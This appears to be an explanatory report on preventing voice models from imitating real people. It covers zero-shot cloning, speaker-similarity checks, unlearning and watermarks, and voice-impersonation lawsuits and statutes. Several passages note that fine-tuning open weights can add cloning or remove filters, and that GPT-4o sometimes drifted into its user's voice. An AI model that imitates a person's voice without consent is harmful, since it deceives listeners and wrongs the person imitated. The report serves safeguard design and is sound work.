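# Preventing generative voice models from reproducing identifiable real people's voices

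## How a voice model comes to sound like a real person

Speech synthesis is the production of spoken audio by computer. Its most common form, text-to-speech, turns written words into speech. The speech researcher Simon King explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) that a classical commercial system had a few voices, fixed when engineers built it, and that each voice belonged to a professional actor recorded in a studio.

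Current systems can also generate new sentences in the voice of a person who appears nowhere in their training data, using a few seconds of that person's recorded speech. Engineers call this zero-shot voice cloning ("zero-shot" because nothing in the model changes to fit the new speaker), and they call the recording the reference clip. The technique has good uses. King traces the phrase "voice cloning" to work on synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. But it also lets anyone who has a clip of a stranger create speech in that person's voice that the person never said. Some models have also produced a real person's voice when nobody asked for it.

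### From text and a clip to speech

King divides text-to-speech into three stages. A front-end determines how to say what the spelling doesn't specify, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model then predicts a compact description of the sound, and a waveform generator turns that description into audio.

Qwen3-TTS, an open model from January 2026, shows how the later stages work now. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that cuts speech into 80-millisecond slices and represents each slice by 16 codes, called tokens. One token carries mainly what the speaker is saying, and the other 15 add acoustic detail. A language model, the kind of network that predicts the next word in a chatbot, predicts the tokens for each slice from the text and the slices before it. A small decoder turns the tokens into sound, and the first audio comes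 out after about a tenth of a second. The developers trained the model on more than five million hours of speech.

Text alone does not determine which voice a model produces. Without a reference clip, a model called VoiceBox produces a different voice each time, depending on the random noise from which generation starts. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes use of this variation. When a reference clip is supplied, it determines the voice. Qwen3-TTS accepts the clip in two forms. The model can receive it as tokens, together with a transcript, and generate the new sentence as a continuation of the recording, which better preserves the speaker's rhythm and melody. Alternatively, a separate network, the speaker encoder, can reduce the clip to one list of numbers, a speaker embedding, which the model receives as an extra input. In ZONOS3-Mini, a small model released in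 November 2026, the list has 192 numbers (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026, *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*).

According to King, a single embedding of 192 numbers is not enough to reconstruct a speaker, but it can steer a model that can already generate that speaker or someone who sounds similar. Embeddings mostly capture the physical side of a voice, such as the effect of the vocal tract, and miss accent and personal habits of phrasing. King thinks VALL-E, a Microsoft model that takes a three-second clip directly, is probably limited to the range of voices in its training data, because its demonstration samples fail to reproduce Scottish accents. On this account, a clone depends mostly on what the model learned in training, and the clip does little more than select from the voices the model can already produce.

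### Scoring how close two voices are

Speaker embeddings have a second use, which matters for nearly every safeguard. Speaker verification means deciding automatically whether two recordings come from the same person. Engineers train a network on a very large number of speakers until clips of the same speaker give embeddings that lie close together. The usual score for closeness is cosine similarity, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how nearly two embeddings point the same way:

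cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For example, if embeddings had only three numbers, a reference clip might give (2, 1, 2), a generated sentence (2, 2, 1), and a recording of a stranger (1, -2, 2). The squares of the numbers in each embedding add up to 9, so each has length √9 = 3.

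- Clip and generated sentence: (2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89.
- Clip and stranger: (2×1 + 1×(-2) + 2×2) / (3×3) = 4/9, or about 0.44.

Doubling every number in one list would leave both scores unchanged, because the scores depend only on direction. A score of 0.89 does not mean there is an 89% chance that the speakers are the same. Measuring how strongly the score supports that conclusion requires a further step, calculating a likelihood ratio.

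To act on a score, a service has to choose a similarity threshold, the value above which two voices count as the same speaker. Suppose it blocks anything that scores above 0.70 against a protected singer. The singer's sister, reading her own words, scores 0.74 and is blocked. This is a false alarm, in which the service flags an acceptable voice. A clone of the singer played over a poor phone line scores 0.65 and gets through, which is a miss. No threshold can block the clone and allow the sister, because she scores higher than the clone does. Lowering it to 0.60 catches the clone but still blocks the sister, while raising it to 0.80 clears her but still misses the clone.

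Real systems have the same problem. In one test from *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 15 people who were absent from the model's training data. They compared voices using an embedding network whose default threshold for a match is 0.86. On average, the clones scored 0.90 against their own reference clips and 0.91 against the averaged embedding of whichever of the other 14 people they most resembled. A check set at 0.86 would often have matched a clone to the wrong person as well as the right one. That threshold applies only to this network, and a successful clone may score 0.6 on another.

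High similarity scores also need careful interpretation. Across the ZONOS3-Mini tests, clones averaged 0.81 against the reference clip, while a second genuine recording of the same speaker averaged 0.74. In the last stage of training, Clark and colleagues rewarded the model partly for scoring well on the same verification network they then used for the test, so the higher average does not mean that the clones sound more like the speakers than the speakers themselves do. The clones' advantage also comes entirely from clean read speech. On recordings made in everyday conditions, the real speakers scored slightly higher, 0.79 to 0.77.

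### How little audio a clone needs

Hu and colleagues advertise cloning from three seconds of speech. That is roughly one spoken sentence, less than many voicemail greetings contain.

More reference audio brings the clone closer to the real voice. *RSE-TTS* (2026) compared clones of 30 speakers with a separate genuine recording of each person. Mean similarity was 0.38 with 3 seconds of reference audio, 0.45 with 6, 0.52 with 12 and 0.57 with 24. The 3-second figure is somewhat inflated, because an auxiliary embedding always came from the full 24 seconds. The Turkish system in *Alania-2* (2026), tested on only four speakers, went from 0.56 at 5 seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds. It broke down with longer clips, and at 60 seconds its character error rate was 47%. Human listeners seem less sensitive to length. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), they rated similarity at 3.87 with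 a 2-second clip and 4.03 with an 8-second clip, each with a margin of about 0.1.

Sound quality can matter as much as length. Background noise 12 decibels below the speech made the Turkish model skip 29% to 49% of the words. But a few seconds of clean speech are easy to find from anyone who has posted a video, and computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. ZONOS3-Mini, which anyone can download, generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone.

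### Assistants that take in speech and answer in speech

Older voice assistants chain together a speech recogniser, a text language model and a text-to-speech system. Only text passes between them, as *TASTE2* (2026) points out, so the user's tone and pace never reach the language model. This also has a safety benefit, because the user's voice never reaches the text-to-speech system.

Speech-to-speech models lack that separation. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at NVIDIA that handles three parallel streams: the user's audio, the assistant's text and the assistant's audio. The model is full-duplex, meaning that it can generate the assistant's speech while still taking in the user's. To set the voice, the developers place a short sample on the assistant's audio stream before the conversation starts, and the model continues in that voice. Its speech scored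 0.57 for voice similarity to the sample, while four other assistants without this control scored between 0.00 and 0.10.

In a design like this, the user's voice and the assistant's voice are the same kind of data inside one network. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the user's identity remains in a model's internal signals. They trained a speaker verification system on those of Moshi, the open model on which PersonaPlex builds, and reached an equal error rate of 6.4%. This is the error rate at the threshold where wrong matches and missed matches are equally frequent, and guessing would give 50%. A second model, SALM-Duplex, whose input stage came from speech recognition, gave 28.5%, so design choices make a large difference. The experiment did not test whether either model ever speaks in the user's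 voice, but it showed that the information needed to do so is present and builds up within the first few turns of a conversation.

### Five routes to an imitation nobody agreed to

The plainest case is when a user supplies a clip of someone's voice, because the model is then working as its developers intended. The controls are consent checks before cloning, block-list searches, watermarks and speaker unlearning. A block-list search tests whether a voice is too close to that of anyone on a list of protected people. A watermark is an inaudible signal by which software can later recognise the audio. Speaker unlearning changes a trained model, or its internal signals during use, so that it no longer reproduces chosen people's voices. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes a method that steers the internal signals, and reports that this works even for people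 who were not in the training data.

An assistant can drift into its user's voice, as OpenAI saw on rare occasions while testing GPT-4o (*GPT‑4o System Card*, 2024). OpenAI's current full-duplex models seem to do better. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers found the models' behaviour on voice cloning and impersonation within policy by default, but it gives no rates. Developers can train the assistant to keep to preset voices that they choose and supply. They can also run an allow-list check, which tests whether the speech matches the one voice the assistant is supposed to use. This check blocks speech with a low similarity score, whereas a block-list search blocks speech with a high one, so raising the threshold makes the allow-list check stricter and the block-list search more lenient.

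A model can reproduce a voice it learned in training when a prompt names or describes the speaker. Developers collect training data online, where there are many hours of famous people's speech. King complains that nobody has properly analysed which speakers are in the big datasets, and thinks it highly likely that they include the celebrities in popular cloning demonstrations. It is less clear how often a name alone is enough for voices than for faces. *NAMESAKES* (2026) describes how image generators often reproduce a celebrity's face from the name. The nearest speech example is weaker, because the system in *MemeBuddy* (2026), which makes memes accessible through audio, uses written rules to match a celebrity's publicly known tone and pacing, and this may copy their manner of speaking without copying their voice. Developers can remove people from the training data, apply unlearning, refuse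 names in prompts and check the output against a block list. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that speakers from the training data are harder to suppress through unlearning than speakers who were not in it.

A preset voice released with a product can sound like a real person other than the actor the developer hired, even though the actor consented. An allow-list check can't catch this resemblance because everything the preset says matches the approved actor's voice. Searching a block-list for similar voices and testing the preset with a panel of listeners can help before release. If the resemblance is discovered later, the developer can withdraw the voice.

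A voice model can come to sound like a real person when someone alters its open weights, which are model files that anyone can download, run and change. Users can leave out any filter the developer placed around the model, and they can add abilities. Roy and colleagues raised Moshi's score for similarity to a supplied voice from 0.10 to 0.57 with six hours of training on eight graphics processors. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes turning a video generator with no control over voices into a voice cloner with one added layer and a fairly short round of training. Downloaded files keep only the controls built into the model itself, such as data removal, unlearning and a built-in watermark, and further training may undo these.

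### Use, likeness and agreement

Arguments about a copied voice often confuse three questions: whether a developer used the person's recordings, whether the output sounds like the person, and whether the person agreed. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

Zero-shot cloning is designed to imitate people whose recordings were not in the model's training data. Lertpetchpun and colleagues therefore argue that deleting a person's recordings from the training data does not stop a model from cloning that person from a clip. Developers can also use recordings to build a model without aiming to imitate the speakers. Roy and colleagues used 26,296 voice samples, some from a collection of celebrity interviews, to produce artificial conversations for training. They switched to synthetic voices for the version they released to the public, citing data privacy.

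The limits of a person's consent depend on what they were asked. *Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (2026) used recorded conversations that the researchers were free to study but had committed not to use to clone the contributors. They wanted PersonaPlex to take over one side of each conversation, and it would have continued in that speaker's voice, so they first converted that side to a ready-made ElevenLabs voice. They had to check the terms to learn what the speaker had allowed, because a similarity score could have shown only whether the conversion had hidden the speaker.

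## Court cases over imitated voices

In the United States, people who object to an imitation of their voice rely mostly on the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their identity. This right comes from state law, so its scope varies across the country. Federal copyright law offers less protection because it covers a particular recording but lets others make a new one that sounds the same. Judges developed the main rules in disputes over human impersonators, and courts now have to apply them to synthetic voices too.

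### Human impersonators

In 1985 an advertising agency working for Ford asked Bette Midler to sing one of her hits in a car commercial, but she declined. The agency had a licence for the song, so it hired one of her former backing singers. The lawyer Vondran (2026) recounts in *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court* that the agency told the singer to imitate Midler's performance as closely as possible.

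In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Bette Midler had a case under California law. The court held only that advertisers commit a wrong when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later ordered Ford's advertising agency to pay her $400,000.

California also has a statute, section 3344 of its Civil Code, that covers the knowing commercial use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness. The *Midler* judges read it as covering only the plaintiff's actual voice, so it did not apply to a commercial sung by a backing singer. They also reasoned that "likeness" means a visual image. Midler won instead under California's common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, which can cover sound-alikes. The 1988 case did not address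 whose voice it is when a model generates new speech after training on someone's recordings.

In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) the same court applied the common-law rule to a Doritos commercial. Tom Waits, a singer known for his rough voice, refused on principle to appear in advertising. Frito-Lay's agency wrote a jingle modelled on one of his songs and hired a singer who had spent years perfecting an imitation of him. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation, and the appeals court upheld both sums.

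A plaintiff who relies on these two cases has to prove that the voice was distinctive and widely known, and that the defendant deliberately imitated it for a commercial purpose. A voice is distinctive if it has qualities that listeners connect with one person. The trial judge in *Waits* told jurors that the imitation had to be close enough for people who knew Waits's voice to believe he was singing. The judge said it was not enough for the commercial to remind them of him or copy his musical style.

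Deliberate imitation was easy to prove against both agencies because each had wanted the star's voice and then looked for a substitute. Commercial use was also plain, since both recordings were advertisements. A preset voice in an AI product is a harder case. Its developers may never have thought of the person it resembles, and the voice is part of the product they sell, with no advertisement that seems to carry anyone's endorsement.

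### Clones of two working actors

*Lehrman v. Lovo*, a New York case, concerns deliberate cloning of the voices of Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, professional voice actors who are not stars. In 2019 and 2020, buyers using pseudonyms hired them through the freelance marketplace Fiverr and assured them that the recordings were for internal and academic research. The buyers later proved to work for Lovo, which sells AI voice-over software. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc*, the actors allege that Lovo trained its voice generator on the recordings and sold customers clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

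Lovo asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case, and Judge Paul Oetken ruled on the request in July 2025. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The ruling therefore settles several points of law but does not establish what Lovo did.

The trademark claims failed. The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, forbids sellers to mislead the public about who is associated with a product, and Waits had used it successfully. Oetken accepted that a voice can work like a trademark, for example when a celebrity's voice makes people believe the celebrity endorses something. But Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami explain in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* that he treated the actors' voices as the product itself. A customer who chose "Kyle Snow" was buying a sound and had no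 particular reason to think that Lehrman endorsed Lovo's software. Lovo also told customers that the voices were clones. Its statement that it held "full commercial rights" may have been false, but the Act's false advertising rules cover a product's nature, qualities and origin, and Oetken held that they do not cover a false statement about licences.

Copyright law helped the actors only where Lovo had used an actual recording. Sage could pursue her claim that Lovo played her recording in investor presentations and YouTube videos, because Fiverr's basic licence does not allow commercial use and Lovo had not paid for a broader one. The clones were new recordings, and the Copyright Act expressly permits a new recording that imitates an old one, however closely. Since the clones did not infringe, Lovo's customers did not infringe by using them, so the actors' claim that Lovo had contributed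 to its customers' infringement also failed.

The claims under New York's right-of-publicity law survived. Sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law forbid the use of a person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without consent. Lovo argued that the law did not cover living people, because a 2021 amendment had added protection for digital replicas of dead people. Oetken concluded instead that legislators had added the dead because everyone agreed that the law already covered the living. He also thought that courts should apply such a statute to new technology, since excluding digital clones would defeat its purpose. The actors had alleged that the clones were recognisable as them and that Lovo used the voices to attract and keep subscribers, which was enough at this stage.

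Lovo also argued that the actors had sued too late, because claims under sections 50 and 51 have a one-year time limit. Oetken agreed that the limit applied but let the claims proceed, because the model arguably reproduces the actors' voices again whenever a customer generates a new clip. If other judges follow him, a developer cannot avoid such claims by waiting for the year to pass while it keeps selling the voice.

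The contract claims survived because of the messages on Fiverr. New York requires some contracts to be in writing and signed. Lovo argued that online messages under false names did not qualify, but Oetken held that they could. The messages covered the recordings, the price and the limits on use, including a restriction to "academic research purposes only". The actors had also delivered the work and been paid. Oetken dismissed a separate fraud claim because it repeated the contract claims.

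The actors also challenged Lovo's statement about "full commercial rights" under New York's consumer protection law, which covers more kinds of misleading statement than the Lanham Act does. They said that customers paid for a voice they could use freely but got one whose commercial use broke New York law. Oetken allowed the actors to bring this claim, although they were not Lovo's customers, because they said they had lost work to the clones.

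Few people whose voices end up in a model have a written promise like the one on Fiverr, so for most of them the part of the ruling that matters is on sections 50 and 51. Midler had to show that the public knew her voice. New York's statute protects unknown people as well as famous ones, so Lehrman and Sage had to show instead that a listener could recognise theirs.

### A radio host and a hired actor

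David Greene has a harder case to prove against Google, because he never dealt with the company. Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news programme on the American network NPR, for nearly a decade. Google's NotebookLM turns uploaded documents into a podcast-style conversation between a male and a female synthetic host. Journalists and users told Greene that the male host sounded like him, and in January 2026 he sued Google in a California state court.

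Greene (2026) alleges in *Complaint* that Google trained its voice model on his broadcasts. He separately alleges that Google, whatever technical method it used, deliberately made the host sound so much like him that ordinary listeners mistook the voice for his.

Greene's accusation that Google trained on his recordings is mostly inference. He cites his fame, Google's ability to collect radio and podcast audio, and the closeness of the voices, which he supports with a forensic company's similarity score. He also claims that his mannerisms could not appear in the output unless his recordings had been in the training data. This argument is weak because zero-shot cloning can imitate a speaker from a short sample without training on their recordings, and an actor who happened to speak like Greene would leave the same impression on listeners.

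The accusation of imitation depends more on what listeners heard. Greene quotes a commentator at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, who wrote that one of the hosts "sounded eerily like former 'Morning Edition' host David Greene". This is useful evidence because the commentator named him without prompting. But Greene also quotes a reviewer for a travel-industry site who heard the flow and cadence of a typical NPR explainer and named nobody. Google could cite that review to argue that its host has a generic public-radio style.

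Greene wants damages and a share of Google's profits. He says the resemblance has made his voice harder to license, and he points to Speechify, a text-to-speech company that signed contracts with Gwyneth Paltrow, Snoop Dogg and others before it offered AI versions of their voices. Google calls the allegations baseless. A spokesperson told reporters that the sound of the male voice "is based on a paid professional actor Google hired", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

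The two sides first fought over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court in March 2026, arguing that Greene was really complaining about the copying of his recordings, which is a matter for copyright law (Google, 2026). Federal copyright law overrides (preempts) state-law claims that overlap with it. If Google had won this argument, Greene would have lost his state claims and been left with copyright law, which does not stop anyone from imitating a voice.

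Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent Greene's case back to state court in July 2026. His *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) applies a two-part test, under which copyright preempts a state claim only if the claim concerns the kind of thing copyright covers and the rights involved are equivalent to those of a copyright owner. Breyer needed only the first part. He found that Greene's claims were about NotebookLM's output, a voice like Greene's, and that any copying was only a means of producing it. Copyright covers works fixed in a medium such as a recording, and a voice, unlike a performance, cannot be fixed in that way.

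Google argued that *Midler* was different because a human had imitated the voice in that case. Breyer disagreed, writing that the *Midler* judges had ruled on voice imitation in general and that Greene's claims were "just like those in Midler, but with AI rather than a voice actor".

Copyright can still defeat other such claims. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), a singer sued Sony over a sample of her recording, and the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law preempted her publicity claim because Sony had used only the recording. Breyer added that Greene's unfair competition claim would fail in the same way to the extent that it was based on copying itself. A plaintiff who wants to stay in state court therefore has reason to emphasize the training data less and the sound of the product more.

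Greene's law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, describes the order as an early victory. It was, but Breyer decided only where the case belonged and did not reach Google's argument that Greene had no valid claim. Google then made that argument in state court by filing a demurrer, a California motion used to argue that the alleged facts would not break the law even if true. Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, reported on October 29, 2026, that a judge had overruled the demurrer, so Google now has to answer the allegations. No court has yet found that listeners mistake the host for Greene, that Google meant them to, or that it trained anything on his broadcasts.

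### The arguments for the defence

Google's best argument may be that many people sound alike. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made this point in a comment in PC Gamer's *A radio host is suing Google for an AI-generated voice*. He said Greene may win if a jury finds that the voice is fully his, but may not if the jury hears a typical presenter's delivery, which the model learned from a large dataset and Greene happens to share.

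Some invented figures show why coincidence deserves to be taken seriously. Suppose that a preset voice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of resembling any particular well-known broadcaster closely enough to fool listeners, and that there are 1,000 such broadcasters. The chance that it resembles at least one of them is

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10%

A company with 20 presets has 20,000 chances of a match, and for at least one match the figure is

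1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

This assumes that resemblances are independent, which is unrealistic because broadcasters often sound alike. Still, a rule that required only resemblance would probably apply to some developers who had done nothing except hire actors.

The actors have interests too. If Greene could stop Google from using another man's natural voice, he could in effect stop that man from taking a good deal of work. *Midler* and *Waits* do not extend to natural voices, because both hired singers were imitating someone else's voice at their employer's request. OpenAI relied on a similar distinction in 2024. It withdrew its Sky voice after Scarlett Johansson objected, but said the voice was another actor's natural one.

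Hiring an actor is not a complete defense, though, since Ford's agency also hired a consenting professional and lost. Much depends on what the developer asked for. Vondran expects the two sides to dispute who Google's actor was, what instructions the actor received, whether anyone at Google mentioned Greene or NPR while choosing the voice, and whether test listeners were asked whom it resembled. A casting brief that asked for a warm, conversational presenter would help Google, but one that included clips of *Morning Edition* would closely resemble the instructions to Midler's backing singer.

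Google could also argue that a voice inside a product is not advertising, since it doesn't tell NotebookLM users that Greene recommends the product. This argument seems less promising, because section 3344 covers the use of a voice "on or in products" as well as in advertisements, and in the Lovo case Oetken accepted that attracting subscribers was a commercial purpose. Google may have a stronger argument about the amount of any damages, because NotebookLM has many features and it would be hard to determine how much of its revenue came from one host's resemblance to Greene.

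### Claims over training recordings

Other plaintiffs object to the use of their recordings, whatever the resulting model sounds like. Lehrman and Sage also made this claim. Oetken dismissed it because they had not explained how the training process infringed their copyright, but he allowed them to try again and thought they could easily fix the omission. Lovo had devoted only one sentence to its defense that the training was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without consent, and Oetken told the company it would need a fuller argument next time. His ruling leaves open whether a developer may train a voice model on recordings without permission.

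Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems or other voice technology. In August 2026, both companies were asking federal judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). A narrator who relies on copyright faces an extra difficulty because the publisher often owns the recording.

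Plaintiffs in Illinois can also sue under privacy law, which requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting their voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify a speaker. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit accusing Meta of collecting voiceprints from Messenger users. Such a claim can succeed even if nobody's voice was imitated. If speaker embeddings count as voiceprints, a developer may also need people's consent before computing embeddings from their recordings to block imitations of their voices.

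### Rulings in China, Germany and India

The Beijing Internet Court issued a full judgment on a cloned voice in April 2024. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings and gave them to a software company. The software company used them to make a text-to-speech voice, which other firms resold. China's Civil Code protects a person's voice in much the same way as their portrait. The judges held that this protection extends to an AI voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can link its tone, intonation and manner of speaking to a particular person. Owning the copyright in the recordings did not give the media company the right to license a clone of the actor's voice.

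The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay the actor 250,000 yuan, then about $35,000. It did not order the firms further down the chain to pay damages because it found they were not at fault. So the actor could establish a violation by showing that people would recognise her, but who had to pay depended on what each company knew or should have checked.

In August 2025 a Berlin regional court ruled against a YouTuber who had used an AI imitation of a well-known dubbing actor's voice in two videos. German law has long treated a person's voice as part of their personality, and the judges saw no reason to treat AI imitation differently from human impersonation. They awarded the actor €4,000, their estimate of what a licence would have cost. The award is much smaller than Waits's and is unlikely to deter a large company.

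Indian judges have acted faster but less conclusively. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh a temporary order against several websites and companies, some of which offered tools for converting any recording into his voice. The judge considered that supplying such a tool without the singer's permission violates his personality rights. This goes further than the Berlin ruling, which concerned someone who used an imitation rather than the software's maker. But the judge issued the order without first hearing the defendants, and a full trial could end differently.

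### Whether resemblance is enough

The decisions differ in how far they had to go into copying and intent, and in how much they settled.

| Case | Where the voice came from | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Midler* (1988) and *Waits* (1992) | Singers who imitated the stars on request | Final: juries awarded damages |
| *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025) | A model allegedly trained on the actors' recordings | Publicity, contract and some other claims may proceed |
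| *Greene v. Google* (2026) | Disputed: Greene's broadcasts or a hired actor | Case belongs in state court, and Google must answer |
| Beijing (2024) | A model trained on the actor's recordings | Judgment for the actor, with damages |
| Berlin (2025) | An AI imitation in two videos | Judgment for the actor, with damages |
| Bombay (2024) | AI tools that copy a singer's voice | Temporary order only |

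A plaintiff does not always have to show that a recording was copied. Neither Ford's agency nor Frito-Lay's used the singers' own recordings in the commercials, and both lost. Proof that a developer trained a model on the plaintiff's recordings can still help, because it makes a coincidental resemblance much less likely. In California, it may also bring the claim under section 3344, if judges continue to read that statute as requiring use of the plaintiff's actual voice.

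California's common law requires the imitation to be deliberate, and section 3344 requires a knowing use. If Google's account is true and nobody there had Greene in mind, he should lose on both claims even if the resemblance is strong. New York's section 51, by contrast, lets a jury add punitive damages when a defendant acted knowingly, which implies that a defendant who did not know can still owe ordinary damages. But Lovo's cloning was allegedly deliberate, so Oetken did not have to decide whether a defendant is liable when an actor's natural voice resembles a stranger's by accident.

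A developer's state of mind can also change after release. Suppose a company chose its actor in good faith, and hundreds of users then asked whether the voice belonged to a particular presenter. The original choice would still be innocent, but keeping the voice or featuring it in later advertising would be harder to defend as accidental. Vondran lists Google's response to such complaints among the facts that could matter in Greene's case.

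## Statutes on digital replicas and the duties of toolmakers

Midler and Waits won partly because the public already knew their voices. Legislators have since written laws that protect people who are not famous. Some of these laws also apply to toolmakers, the companies and individuals who supply the software. Most of the American texts use the term "digital replica" for a realistic computer-made imitation of a person's voice or appearance.

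### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act took effect on July 1, 2024, and protects every individual. It defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the recording contains the real voice or a simulation (quoted in Chambers, *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, 2026). A plaintiff therefore needs a voice that listeners can recognise, but not a national reputation. The Act also covers human sound-alikes (Latham & Watkins, *The ELVIS Act*).

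Manatt's *Tennessee's ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals' Voices* sets out three grounds for a claim. The first is knowingly using a voice for purposes such as advertising or fundraising. The second is making a person's voice available to the public while knowing that the person did not authorise it, even if nothing is sold. The third is distributing software or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's" voice, while knowing that the use is unauthorised. A violation is also a misdemeanour.

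The tool clause plainly covers a model built to imitate one singer, but a zero-shot cloner that works from any reference clip is a harder case. Its maker would argue that the tool can produce speech in any voice, including the customer's own, so imitating a particular individual is not its purpose. A plaintiff would answer that every clone imitates some particular person and that cloning is all the tool does. The knowledge requirement favours the maker, who usually does not know whose clip a customer will upload.

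According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the Act's fair use exemption covers news, public affairs and sports broadcasts, along with comment, criticism and scholarship. It also covers satire and parody.

### California and New York

Both states passed narrower laws. Since January 1, 2025, section 3344.1 of California's Civil Code has let heirs sue anyone who produces or distributes an unauthorised digital replica of a dead person in a film, programme or sound recording. The dead person's voice or likeness must have had commercial value, and the replica must be "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as that person. Protection lasts 70 years after death, and heirs can recover at least $10,000. They do not have to prove that the defendant knew there was no consent. The exceptions include news, criticism, parody, documentaries and fleeting uses. Living Californians still rely on section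 3344 and the common-law rule from *Midler*.

New York's section 50-f protects performers for 40 years after they die. As first enacted, it applied to a replica so realistic that "a reasonable observer would believe" the performer had given the performance. The state strengthened the requirement for heirs' consent in December 2025. Living New Yorkers rely on sections 50 and 51, which Judge Oetken applied to Lovo's voice clones.

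The two states also regulate what living performers can sign away. A contract clause has no effect if all three of these conditions hold: it lets a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. New York's law on these contracts applies only when "a layperson would not be able to readily distinguish" the simulation from the real voice. This test is stricter than asking whether a listener can tell whom the simulation imitates, so it could exclude a rough clone of a famous singer that is easy to identify but obviously synthetic.

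Neither state's replica laws contain a clause for toolmakers like Tennessee's. A company whose own service generates a replica of a dead Californian might still count as having produced it.

### The NO FAKES bill

Congress has been considering a national law since 2023. The NO FAKES Act made its fourth appearance on May 20, 2026, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18. On September 30 Senator Marsha Blackburn, who co-wrote the bill, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can stop. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill has not become law.

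The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every person a federal right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. The right would last ten years after death, and heirs who kept using the voice publicly could renew it for up to 70. A replica must be "computer-generated", "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as the person, so the bill would not cover human impersonators. A living adult could license a replica for at most ten years at a time, in a signed document that describes the intended uses.

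One ground of liability is making an unauthorised replica available to the public. Generating one in private is not enough. The other ground is supplying a tool that meets any of these conditions:

- its primary design purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals";
- it has only limited commercial use apart from that;
- its supplier markets it for that, or knowingly works with someone who does.

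This structure seems to come from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which uses nearly the same three conditions to ban devices for breaking copy protection. A general voice cloner sold to audiobook publishers would meet none of the conditions. A downloadable model of one pop star's voice would meet the first if the star had not agreed to it. A general cloner would meet the third if its maker advertised it as a way to make a named actor say anything.

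A supplier is not liable for replicas merely for offering a tool that meets none of the conditions. Google might argue that this protection extends to a preset voice, since the public hears the voice only by using a service. That argument would be weaker if the company itself played the voice in an advertisement.

For a toolmaker to be liable, the bill also requires that it actually know the replica or tool is unauthorised, or deliberately avoid finding out. A company that is not an online service escapes liability if it withdraws the material as soon as feasible after learning of the problem. A developer who received a credible complaint about a preset voice would therefore have a strong reason to act quickly.

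The committee added a defence for "purely coincidental" resemblance, but it applies only if the person has no public recognition or the voice has no commercial value. Greene probably has both public recognition and a commercially valuable voice. In a case like his, a company could not win under this bill just by proving that its actor happened to sound like the plaintiff. It would have to show that it did not know of the resemblance, or that listeners could not readily identify the voice as his. This rule is stricter for developers than California common law, which requires deliberate imitation, and it gives less protection to actors who naturally sound like someone famous.

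The minimum award for each work or tool would be $5,000 against an individual and $25,000 against most companies. An online service that had made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 for a single work. Plaintiffs could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits if those came to more.

The bill would preserve state claims that existed on January 2, 2025, including claims against toolmakers, so it would leave *Midler* and the ELVIS Act in place. New York's December 2025 changes came after that date, so the federal law might override them where the replica appears in a film, song or other expressive work.

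### Removing replicas and matching repeat uploads

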